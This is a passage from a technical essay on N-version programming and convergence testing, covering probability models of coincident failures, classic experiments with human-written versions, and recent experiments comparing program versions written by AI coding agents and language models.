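The "equally reliable" condition matters because adding a weaker author purely for variety may make joint failures more likely than using two authors of the better kind. Suppose both kinds find the same 1% of payments hard, but one kind fails on them half the time and the other a tenth of the time. Two authors of the better kind fail together with probability 0.0001, and a mixed pair with probability 0.0005.

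### From failing together to matching

In both models, a coincident failure occurs whenever two versions are wrong on the same input, even if their outputs differ and a comparison would expose the error. If each input has only one correct output, a comparison misses an error only when both versions give the same wrong output. The probability of coincident failure is therefore an upper bound on the probability that a comparison misses an error.

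This bound is exact if the versions report only "allow" or "refuse", since two wrong answers then always match. The real figure is lower if they also report their totals, because authors who make different mistakes will usually calculate different totals.

The chance that an accepted version is wrong on a random payment has two parts:

P(wrong) = P(wrong, and the versions disagree) + P(wrong, but the versions agree)

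The first part can't be larger than the disagreement rate, which the project can measure. After a million random tests with no disagreements, the bank can be 95% confident that this rate is below 3 in a million. The second part can't be larger than the probability of coincident failure, which no number of comparisons can measure. For the average pair of AI authors in the example, this second limit is 0.0025, more than 800 times the first. For a human and an AI author whose hard payments do not overlap, it is 0.000001, a third of the first, so the combined limit depends mainly on the number of tests.

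The difficulty function also omits how failures are distributed among authors, which matters a great deal in a convergence test. A difficulty of 0.5 on the hard payments can arise in two ways. Every author may make scattered slips and fail on a random half of these payments, in which case two versions will disagree on about half of them and a large test will soon reveal the problem. Alternatively, half of the authors may misread the rule and fail on every hard payment, while the rest get them all right.

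If we ignore the rare slips elsewhere, a misreading makes half of all pairs disagree. In a quarter of pairs both versions are right, and in the remaining quarter both are wrong on every hard payment. Half of the pairs that match at the first attempt are therefore wrong on 1% of all payments, and running more comparisons will not change that. The model gives the same joint failure probability, 0.0025, for misreadings and for slips because it averages over pairs one input at a time. A project that relies on agreement should worry much more about misreadings than about slips, even if both cause the same number of failures.

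Popov and Littlewood analysed two extreme cases of comparison testing, assuming that authors repair every fault a test reveals without introducing new ones. If joint failures never produce identical outputs, comparing versions is as good as a perfect oracle. If they always do, testing makes each version more reliable but does not improve a 1-out-of-2 system, a pair that fails only when both versions fail. The repairs remove only failures that the other version would have covered. After exhaustive testing in this case, the two versions fail on exactly the same inputs.

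In the example with two AI authors, each version would improve from 0.0051 to 0.0025, and the joint figure would stay at 0.0025. A bank that plans to run only one of the versions would benefit, but the improvement is modest for the price of a second version. Comparing the versions cannot bring either one below the joint figure. This worst case applies to the payment check if its versions report only their decisions.

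### When the authors are not fully isolated

The models so far assume that nothing connects the authors' work, but real projects send everyone the same clarifications and often the same tests. Popov and Littlewood worked out the effect of a shared test suite. Suppose every version initially fails on 25-hour days, half of the suites the project might generate include such a day, and each author fixes the fault if their suite includes one. With separate suites, the probability that two versions both keep the fault is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With one shared suite, it is 0.5.

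Popov and Littlewood point out, however, that if tests are hard to create but easy to run, it may be better to run both suites on both versions than to keep the suites separate. In the example, a version would then keep the fault only if neither suite included a 25-hour day. The probability that both versions keep it would stay at 0.25, but each version's own chance of keeping it would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Tests are easy to run in convergence testing, so it usually makes sense to run all of them on every version.

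Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to any event that affects both authors and could have turned out differently. Such a common influence adds a third term:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance that the influence creates

Suppose the coordinator sends every author the same note about payments at midnight, and the note is equally likely to be clear or misleading. If it is clear, every author gets these payments right. If it is misleading, each author has an 80% chance of getting them wrong. Before anyone sees the note, an author therefore has a 40% chance of failing. If two authors' failures were statistically independent, both would fail 16% of the time. Because they share the note, both fail 0.5 × 0.8² = 32% of the time.

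Salako and Strigini treat a shared education or shared reference books differently, as a source of common blind spots, which appear in the model as inputs that are hard for both authors even if they never communicate. By the same reasoning, overlapping training data should be modelled as part of the covariance between difficulty functions. Putting coding agents in separate folders keeps them from copying each other but does not change this covariance.

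Salako and Strigini prove several rules for shared influences that a project controls. If the authors are of the same kind, replacing one shared random choice with two separate choices made in the same way never makes the average pair worse. For instance, a project can pick a compiler separately for each version instead of one for both. If the authors are of different kinds, the rule still holds when the influence makes work harder or easier for both at once, as a changed deadline would. They also show that the guarantee for mixing equally good kinds still holds under shared influences.

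Simply dropping a shared round of tests would make the authors more independent, but it would also leave more faults in both versions. Correcting a specification error for everyone is usually worth doing, even though it is a shared influence, because it reduces faults in both versions. Some shared influences, such as a rule that authors must use different algorithms, could even help by making the versions more different, although Salako and Strigini present this as a hope rather than a guaranteed effect.

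### A second version that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might claim that its design has no faults.

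Let *p*A be the PFD of the complex system A, and let *p*B be the probability that the simple system B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it fails. The argument takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. A joint failure therefore requires that A fails on this input and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The probability of joint failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
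3. B's imperfection is a fact about the whole program and not about the current input. If *p*A and *p*B are known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail this time, so the probability is at most *p*A × *p*B.

If version A has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that version B is imperfect, the probability that they fail together is at most 0.00001. For two ordinary versions with PFDs of 0.001 and 0.01, that probability could be as high as 0.001, because every input that makes the first fail might also make the second fail. To justify a lower figure, an assessor would need to know the covariance.

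The bound also applies to comparison testing, at least for the outputs that B produces. If B is perfect, any wrong output from A causes a mismatch.

B must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, and the evidence for that claim would include a formal proof and tests without a single failure. If B fails a test, the claim no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the project must then replace B entirely, whereas authors in an ordinary convergence test repair their versions and continue. Perfection also means doing what the system needs, so even a flawless proof that B meets a mistaken specification does not make B perfect.

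Nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and if assessors see A fail in a way that suggests its developers misunderstood the requirements, they may reasonably start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for causes common to both systems. The bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*A × *p*B, using the assessors' best estimates of *p*A and *p*B. They suggest 0.00001 as a plausible and conservative value for *C*, which would double the bound in the example to 0.00002.

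That value assumes the extensive safety analysis that nuclear plants and aircraft receive. A bank with a one-page specification has no comparable grounds for such a small *C*, which has to cover shared misreadings. Still, by the same argument, a short human-written check of the one property that matters most, with a proof, may be worth more than another full version. If the entire module is simple enough to prove, the project could use the proven version and would have less need of the others.

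### The difficulty functions nobody has

None of these models supplies the difficulty functions. Estimating θ for a single input requires versions from many authors and an oracle to judge them. The bank has only one human-written version, and whether it fails on a given payment is very weak evidence of what proportion of human authors would fail. Salako and Strigini accept that the functions usually can't be estimated in practice, and Popov and Littlewood call the Eckhardt-Lee model essentially conceptual. Researchers can estimate difficulty when they have a large collection of programs for the same small task. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) does this for human-written and AI-written programs. Such estimates may not apply to another module, because difficulty depends on the specification as well as the author.

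A project can avoid part of this problem by checking outputs directly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a PFD is no worse than 0.001. An oracle has to confirm that each of those outputs is correct, and agreement between versions can't replace that check.

Much smaller samples can still be useful. Suppose two matching versions are based on the same misreading of the midnight rule and are wrong on 1% of all payments. If a person who has read the rule correctly works out the answers for 300 randomly chosen payments by hand, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will expose the error.

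## Experiments with human programmers

The probability models explain why separately written versions can fail together, but measuring how often real versions do so requires an experiment with many versions of one program, many shared inputs and an oracle to check every output. Knight and Leveson had all of these for their missile program, which 27 students wrote separately, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Their 1986 results started an argument that lasted years.

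### The Launch Interceptor experiment

The students wrote a procedure called DECIDE for a hypothetical anti-missile system. It receives between 2 and 100 points, each representing a radar echo, and works in four steps:

1. It tests 15 geometric conditions. For example, one is true if any two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, and another if any three consecutive points won't fit inside a circle of a given radius.
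2. It combines the conditions in pairs. An input table specifies "and", "or" or "not used" for each pair, and the results fill a 15-by-15 grid.
3. It reads a further input that lists which conditions matter this time. A condition passes if it does not matter or if its whole row of the grid is true.
4. It gives the signal to launch only if all 15 conditions pass.

On average, the students spent about 48 hours on their programs, more than half of it debugging. Most had worked as programmers for less than a year. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long.

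After each program had passed its 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs did well. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, more than half of all recorded failures.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two of the inputs.

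Some of this would happen by chance. Let p1 to p27 be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program, exactly one program, or more than one program fails on an input are:

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + … + p27/(1 − p27)]

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1

If the versions failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures would be Pmore multiplied by the number of tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives this number as 127, and the observed number was about ten times higher.

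Knight and Leveson tested whether luck could explain the excess. With *K* coincident failures in *n* tests, their statistic was:

z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore))

The test statistic measures the excess in standard deviations. It was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. It is that large in large part because there were a million tests, so the tenfold excess better indicates how much the dependence matters in practice.

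Programs written at the two universities, 3,000 miles apart, failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 71 times, and two Irvine programs failed on all 71 of those inputs. Another Virginia program failed 323 times, and an Irvine program that failed 936 times failed on all 323 of those inputs. Chance would have produced less than one shared failure in any of these pairs. Comparing the two programs in each pair would still have revealed faults, because the less reliable program also failed on hundreds of inputs that the other got right.

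### What lay behind the shared failures

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code. In some cases, different students had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Consistent with this, the students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had caused the most difficulty.

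In other cases, the errors were different but the programs still failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, admit that this puzzled them, since some of the faults were in unrelated parts of the programs. Brilliant and colleagues attribute these shared failures to special inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution. For example, three points that lie almost on a straight line might cause errors in one student's calculation of an angle and another student's calculation of a circle, and both programs would fail.

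Even if both programs reached the same wrong launch decision, comparing all 241 values would still expose the angle and circle mistakes, because the two mistakes affect different conditions.

The program's logic probably contributed too. Bishop thinks the Launch Interceptor problem may be close to a worst case for error masking, because most of its conditions are true if *any* set of points meets some requirement. He estimates that masking could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as independence predicts. The observed excess is at the bottom of that range, so a module with less masking might show a smaller excess. But masking can't be the whole explanation, because Brilliant and colleagues found equivalent errors in the code itself.

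They also concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. By then, this had become the main point of dispute.

### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as they practised it in Los Angeles. Knight and Leveson quote these objections at length in their reply, but they chose the quotations themselves.

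One objection was that the missile programs were coursework by individuals, whereas Avizienis and Lyu had used teams of two, paid to work full-time for 12 weeks, in a rival experiment with flight-control software. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both groups were students. They added that a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that made it fail on some of the same inputs as a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience. That is a single case, and nobody in this dispute had data on professional teams.

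Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests were only a screen. The failure rates support this answer. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

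The critics also thought that a six-page specification gave the programmers too little room to differ. The flight-control specification had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson have the better argument here, because much of the extra length prescribed algorithms. Avizienis and his colleagues themselves wrote that part of it was overspecified. Programmers who follow the same prescribed design will produce similar programs, and a low count of shared faults among them is weak evidence that separate programmers think differently.

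Avizienis and Lyu said that their results contradicted the missile experiment. They had removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. However, they counted faults and did not test whether the versions failed independently, and Brilliant and colleagues had shown that different faults can cause failures on the same input. Later testing found five more faults, including another identical pair. These numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that shared faults are more likely to survive testing.

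Joseph's most useful objection was to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is fair for a system in service, but in a convergence test two different wrong outputs block acceptance, as they should.

In the missile experiment, however, when Knight and Leveson's group held a separate vote on each of the 241 values, the results were identical to the original ones. If two of the three programs had failed by getting different values wrong, the correct program would have been in the majority on every value. So programs that failed together apparently had at least one wrong value in common, though they could still differ on the others.

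The critics' best-supported claim is that a careful process leaves fewer faults to share. Bishop reports about three faults per thousand lines in the missile programs. A later flight-control experiment followed Avizienis's method with more extensive acceptance tests. Its programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, and 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. But a lower fault rate does not justify the assumption of independence, which concerns the faults that remain.

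### Twenty versions for NASA

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. Twenty teams of graduate students at four universities wrote a program that estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), including both Knight and his critic Kelly, published the results. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the group also rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

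According to Bishop's summary of the experiment, the benefit of majority voting depends heavily on which versions a project happens to get. The average group of three still failed a quarter as often as a single version. Between 60% and 80% of the groups, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but one group in ten reduced failures by 20% or less.

Many of the shared faults were nearly identical and came from misunderstanding the specification or the problem. Others had less in common, such as two different faults that affected the code that identifies broken sensors. Each tended to cause a wrong result just after a sensor's status changed, so the versions containing them failed in bursts at the same moments. Walker and Caglayan (1991) analysed 20 such programs in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* and also found that both related and unrelated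 errors can cause coincident failures.

### The same problem in Hong Kong

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote new versions of the sensor program. Cai, Lyu and Vouk ran the finished versions on 100,000 random inputs in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Thirty versions never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, each involving version 34 and one other version. Version 34's programmers had hard-coded intermediate results to suit particular test cases.

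The Hong Kong students worked 17 years after the NASA teams, on another continent and in another programming language, but they made some of the same mistakes. The program had to keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading. Eleven of the 20 NASA teams and four of the 34 Hong Kong teams omitted this step. If three versions were picked at random from the NASA set, there would be about a 14% chance that all three lacked it, and in that case comparing them would probably miss the fault.

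Mistakes were also common in the easy parts. Thirteen Hong Kong teams set the display mode wrongly, although the specification described the display clearly. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid less attention to the display because it was simple. In the probability models, an input can therefore have a high difficulty even if it seems simple.

The Hong Kong teams did make shared mistakes, but acceptance testing with a suite of 1,200 tests removed most of them. The NASA versions had faced 75 acceptance tests and then a certification round with almost the same suite as in Hong Kong, so the number of tests can't be the only reason for the gap. Cai and colleagues credit Hong Kong's stable specification, more orderly process and better teaching. The NASA teams had worked from an early specification that contained errors, and had to incorporate corrections while writing their code.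 No Hong Kong team divided by zero, a mistake that had occurred in the NASA versions.

These factors all changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Chance may also have contributed, because one wrongly initialised variable in one NASA version caused more than half of that experiment's failures.

| | Missile program | NASA | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 | 34 |
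| Random tests | 1,000,000 | 920,746 | 100,000 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | about 21,500 | 57 |
| The same, per 100,000 tests | 126 | about 2,300 | 57 |
| Most versions failing at once | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The Hong Kong count of 57 coincident failures is close to the 63 or so expected if versions failed independently, a figure obtained by multiplying the failure rates for every pair of versions. But the pairs differed widely. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, three times as often as expected by chance. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although about 17 joint failures were expected. Each fault took effect only with certain combinations of broken sensors, and these combinations overlapped for some pairs of faults but not for others. The positive and negative dependence happened to cancel in the total, and there is no reason to expect the same from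 another set of versions.

Cai and colleagues also overestimate the benefit. They calculate that three versions are about 15,000 times as reliable as one by dividing the 57 coincident failures among the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 groups, and under majority voting a joint failure makes all 32 fail. Counting all of them reduces the improvement to about 460 times, which is still very large but rests on only four faulty versions.

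The Shape of Code suggests that the missile programs had a relatively high failure rate because students wrote them. This is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong versions, which students also wrote and which failed on an average of 0.14% of inputs, twice the rate of the missile programs. The two programming problems differ too much for these rates to show whether students write less reliable code than professionals.

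Some critical software has to be far more reliable than any of these programs. In practice, US aviation regulators allow the most critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level. A million tests would almost certainly miss a shared failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

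### Using versions to find each other's faults

The experimenters in Virginia, California and Hong Kong all had an oracle, which a convergence test lacks. Studies in which researchers compared versions to find faults are therefore more relevant.

The reactor project described earlier, known as the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), is the most encouraging of these. Its three teams had experienced programmers and good quality control. When the investigators compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Five faults appeared in one program each, and two appeared in two programs. No fault appeared in all three, so there was always at least one program whose output would differ from that of a faulty one.

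Faults that come from the specification may be most of what remains after ordinary testing. Bishop describes another reactor-protection experiment, KFK, in which 12 of the original 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. In ten cases, two of the three versions shared a fault.

In the later re-run of PODS, comparing the new programs with each other missed only two faults, one of which may have been a reasonable reading of the specification. The investigators found both by comparing the finished programs with the original ones, which also exposed the mistake the originals had shared. A project whose versions already agree could make a similar comparison by commissioning one more version from an author who took no part in the earlier repairs.

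Comparison did less well in two experiments that required a majority vote to expose a fault, but so did the alternatives. On the missile programs, it found as many faults as more laborious methods. Shimeall and Leveson tested five fault-finding methods on eight versions of a different program. According to Bishop, comparing versions detected 123 of 270 faults, and no other method detected more. Each method therefore missed more than half of the faults.

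Knight and Leveson report that, in Shimeall and Leveson's study, even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that the people who devise tests make the same mistakes as the people who write programs. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on ordinary tests to catch the faults that a comparison misses.

### Several versions or one good one

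Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions can beat one good version even though their failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues took up his argument when they repeated the missile experiment with coding agents. On this view, correlation rules out the enormous gains that independence would bring, but a much smaller gain may still justify writing several versions.

In the missile programs, a single version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. Groups of three versions that used a majority vote failed on about 0.004% on average, roughly 18 times less often. Most engineers would welcome that reduction, but it is far smaller than the improvement of about 640 times that independent failures would have given at the same individual failure rates.

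Three versions are a better use of money than one if tripling the effort on a single version would cut its failures by less than a factor of 18. Knight and Leveson wrote in their reply that Shimeall and Leveson's was the only university experiment that had attempted to compare N-version programming with the alternatives. In the NASA experiment the factor was only four, which extra testing of one version could more easily match.

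The argument also holds only if the versions are already fairly good. Bishop calculates the chance that at least two of three versions are fault-free, assuming that faults occur independently in each version. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance of a fault-free majority is also 50%, so the extra versions bring no benefit. If each has a 90% chance, the risk of a faulty majority is between three and four times lower than the risk of a single faulty version, and at 99% it is more than 30 times lower. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that faults in different versions always coincide, whereas a vote can also mask faults that cause failures on different inputs.

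Hatton's argument is about systems that keep all their versions running. A project that compares three versions and then installs only one can fix the faults that the comparison exposes, but it has no other versions running to outvote the installed one when a remaining fault produces a wrong output.

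## Experiments with AI-written versions

Galápagos, a system from 2024, was an early attempt to produce program versions with AI, but it did not test whether they failed independently. Nogueira and colleagues describe how a language model wrote variants of an existing program, so that a compiler fault affecting one variant might not affect the others. The variants had to behave exactly like the original, so any misreading of the requirements in the original would appear in all of them. Later experiments gave the models only a written specification, making it possible to check whether the models make mistakes in the same places.

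### The missile program again

Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each of 23 models wrote the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening tests: 18 in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal.

The researchers then ran the 48 versions on a million random inputs, alongside a reference program they had checked with 82 tests. Twenty-seven versions never failed, compared with six of the 27 human-written programs in 1986. Twenty others failed fewer than 1,000 times each, and the remaining one failed 10,469 times.

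If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115.36 inputs, but they did so on 429. By the test that Knight and Leveson used, the excess is 29.20 standard deviations.

The observed count of coincident failures is 3.7 times the expected count, compared with about ten times for the human programs. This difference does not show that the AI authors were more independent, because the worst version failed so often that it alone accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. The test also counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or eighteen.

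The results for each language are more revealing:

| Language | Versions | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |

The total for all languages is only 429, so the 419 inputs must be nearly the same set in each language. Something about them led several authors in each of Python, Rust and Pascal to write code that handled them incorrectly.

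### A mistake about circles

Two of the program's 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, caused most of the problems. Condition 9 is met when three chosen points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 is met when one set of three points is too spread out to fit inside one circle and another set fits inside a second circle. To check these conditions, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

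The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) form a wide, flat triangle. The smallest circle around them is centred at (4, 0) and has a radius of 4. It passes through the two outer points, and the third lies inside. The circle through all three points is centred at (4, −3) and has a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 4.5, the points fit, but a program with this mistake uses the larger circle and reports that they don't.

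In a triangle with no angle greater than 90 degrees, the two circles are identical, so the mistake has no effect. If one angle is greater than 90 degrees, the mistake matters only when the permitted radius lies between the radii of the two circles, which are 4 and 5 in this example. Random testing can therefore easily miss the fault. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

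Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one seems to be more of a programming error, because "fit inside a circle" has one meaning and the geometry is easy to get wrong. A flat triangle among the specification's examples could still have prevented the fault, and a project that found this mistake in one version would be wise to add one.

None of the 11 Codex versions that passed the screen failed on any of the million inputs. But a team choosing an agent beforehand could not have known this. There was also only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so another run might turn out differently.

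### Two ways to measure an angle

Conditions 3 and 10 caused the disagreement over angles described earlier, and here the specification is at fault. The interior angle is never more than π radians (180 degrees). A program can check whether this angle is less than π − ε, where ε is a given margin, or whether the angle on the other side is more than π + ε.

The two checks can disagree because the tolerance in the supplied comparison function grows with the size of the numbers compared. Suppose the tolerance is one part in a million and ε is 1. A program that measures the interior angle compares it with about 2.14, so the tolerance is about 0.000002. A program that measures the outer angle compares it with about 4.14, so the tolerance is about 0.000004. If the interior angle is 0.000003 below its threshold, the first program will detect the difference, but the second will treat its two numbers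 as equal.

The experiment counted versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro as failures because they measured the outer angle, while the reference program measured the interior angle. If the reference program had measured the outer angle, the versions that measured the interior angle would have failed instead.

The remaining faults were ordinary mistakes. Some versions used a wrong formula for a radius, measured the distance to a line segment instead of the whole line, or did not check whether a condition applied.

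### What voting could not remove

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions, and counted a group as failing on an input when two or more of its members were wrong. On average, a single version failed on 387.44 inputs and a group on 130.99. 56% of single versions never failed, compared with 68% of groups.

The paper presents this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The improvement is real, but much of it comes from outvoting one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times and produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, single versions would average about 173 failures, and the figure for groups is only about a quarter lower.

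The worst group failed on 419 inputs, the same number that appears in every language. If two members of a group have the circle mistake, they outvote the third on each of those inputs. This mistake also seems to explain nearly all the failures that remained after voting. If each of the 5,452 groups that failed at least once had failed exactly 419 times, the average over all groups would have been 132, almost the same as the reported 131.

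On average, the students' programs failed nearly twice as often as the AI-written ones, but groups of three student programs failed less than a third as often as the AI groups. The experiments used different random inputs and different reference programs, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Still, the AI-written programs' lower individual failure rate did not produce better groups, because so many of them shared a mistake.

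### How many faulty pairs would match

The paper does not report how a convergence test would have performed on these versions, but its counts are enough for a calculation.

The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs. In 351 of these, neither version ever failed, which leaves 777 pairs with at least one faulty version. In 121 of those, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In the other 656, comparing outputs would reveal a fault, because on some input one version is right and the other is wrong. Comparison would therefore expose at least 84% of the faulty pairs.

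The figure is an upper limit because two versions that fail on the same input might give different wrong outputs. The wrong outputs are probably the same in most of the 121 pairs, since each condition is either true or false.

A project whose two versions match needs to know what share of matching pairs are wrong. Of the 472 pairs that could match, 351 had no failures and 121 had identical failures, so about a quarter of the matches would be on wrong answers.

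Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and exactly 121 pairs of them are identical. This is possible only if 16 versions are identical to one another, two others are identical to each other, and the remaining three match no other version. The 16 are almost certainly versions with the circle mistake.

| Versions compared | Groups with no failures | Groups with identical failures | Share of matching groups that are wrong |
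|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 351 | 121 | 26% |
| 3 | 2,925 | 560 | 16% |
| 5 | 80,730 | 4,368 | 5% |

Adding versions helps here because there are more failure-free versions (27) than versions in the large faulty group (16).

Changing the agent or the language made little difference to how often two faulty versions had identical failures. Among pairs in which both versions were faulty, 65% of those from the same agent had identical failures, compared with 55% of those from different agents. The figures were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. These percentages also come from the paper's counts and are based on only 210 pairs, most of them drawn from the same 16 versions, so the small differences are weak evidence of an effect.

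These results all come from one specification, which has been in print for decades. Some of the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training, which could have made the versions better, more alike, or both.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues chose breadth over depth, using 224 programming contest problems selected so that most were neither trivial nor hopeless for AI systems. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust), with three styles of prompt and five tries at each combination, producing 201,600 programs. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% that failed three basic tests, then compared the rest.

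They measured the benefit of voting with a ratio called redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of one version)

A value of 1 means that voting gained as much as it would have with independent failures, and 0 means that it gained nothing.

Suppose three versions each fail two of 20 tests. No version passes every test, so their average reliability is zero. If the failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability 0.972, and all 20 with probability 0.972^20, or about 0.57. If only a quarter of such groups passed every test, the effectiveness would be 0.25/0.57, or about 0.44.

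That is close to the 0.43 the researchers found for groups of three and the 0.44 they found for groups of five. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, so the last two versions improved it very little.

The comparison between groups shows what is worth varying:

| What the versions have in common | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
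| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using more than one model increases diversity among the versions most. Changing the language helps a little, and changing the prompt hardly helps, even though one prompt style explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. Code similarity follows the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical, two C++ programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, and two by different models had 0.55. Using the same style of prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 or 0.03.

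The choice of models matters as well as their number. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least in their failures, and groups of versions from these two models had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for three versions and 0.69 for five. Groups from two weak models did badly, and in one case adding versions made the result worse than a single version. No combination beat the strongest model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

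This last result is a strong objection to voting, but it matters less for convergence testing, where a weaker version cannot outvote a stronger one.

### Boundary inputs and hidden causes

The versions' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. For each pair of versions, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed and calculated how far that count exceeded chance. The average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

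Part of that increase comes from the measure itself, which grows with the number of tests. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases. Converting the measure's average for each group to a correlation, where 1 means failing on exactly the same tests, gives roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases. So the overlap is already high on ordinary tests and does seem worse on edge cases, though by less than the published figures suggest.

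This complicates convergence testing, because a careful project deliberately adds boundary inputs, and a match on a boundary input is weaker evidence than a match on other inputs.

The researchers then read about 650 partly correct programs, written for 15 of the problems, to find out why they failed. In one problem, a program had to work out whether values on a grid were connected, based on their arrangement. Although 34 programs got some tests wrong in 16 different patterns, most of them had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were.

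Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. That is a fair description for voting, but the differences are fairly useful for comparison, because a shared mistake that causes different failures still produces disagreements, as it did among the student programs. The AI-written missile programs with the circle mistake were worse for comparison because they failed on exactly the same inputs.

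Other shared faults were easier to see. In one problem, many programs timed out on large inputs because they repeated a step as many times as the input specified instead of using a direct formula. In another, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory. A tester can notice a crash or a timeout without an oracle or a second version, so some of the measured overlap consists of failures that a convergence test would not miss.

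The models were mostly small or old, including Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The researchers left out the largest systems partly because of cost. Unlike coding agents, the models couldn't run their programs and correct them. Four models produced most of the timeouts, and the strongest models had none. So the exact figures probably don't apply to current agents. But the missile experiment used much stronger systems and still found a large shared fault, so the problem probably hasn't gone away.

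### Disagreement as a warning sign

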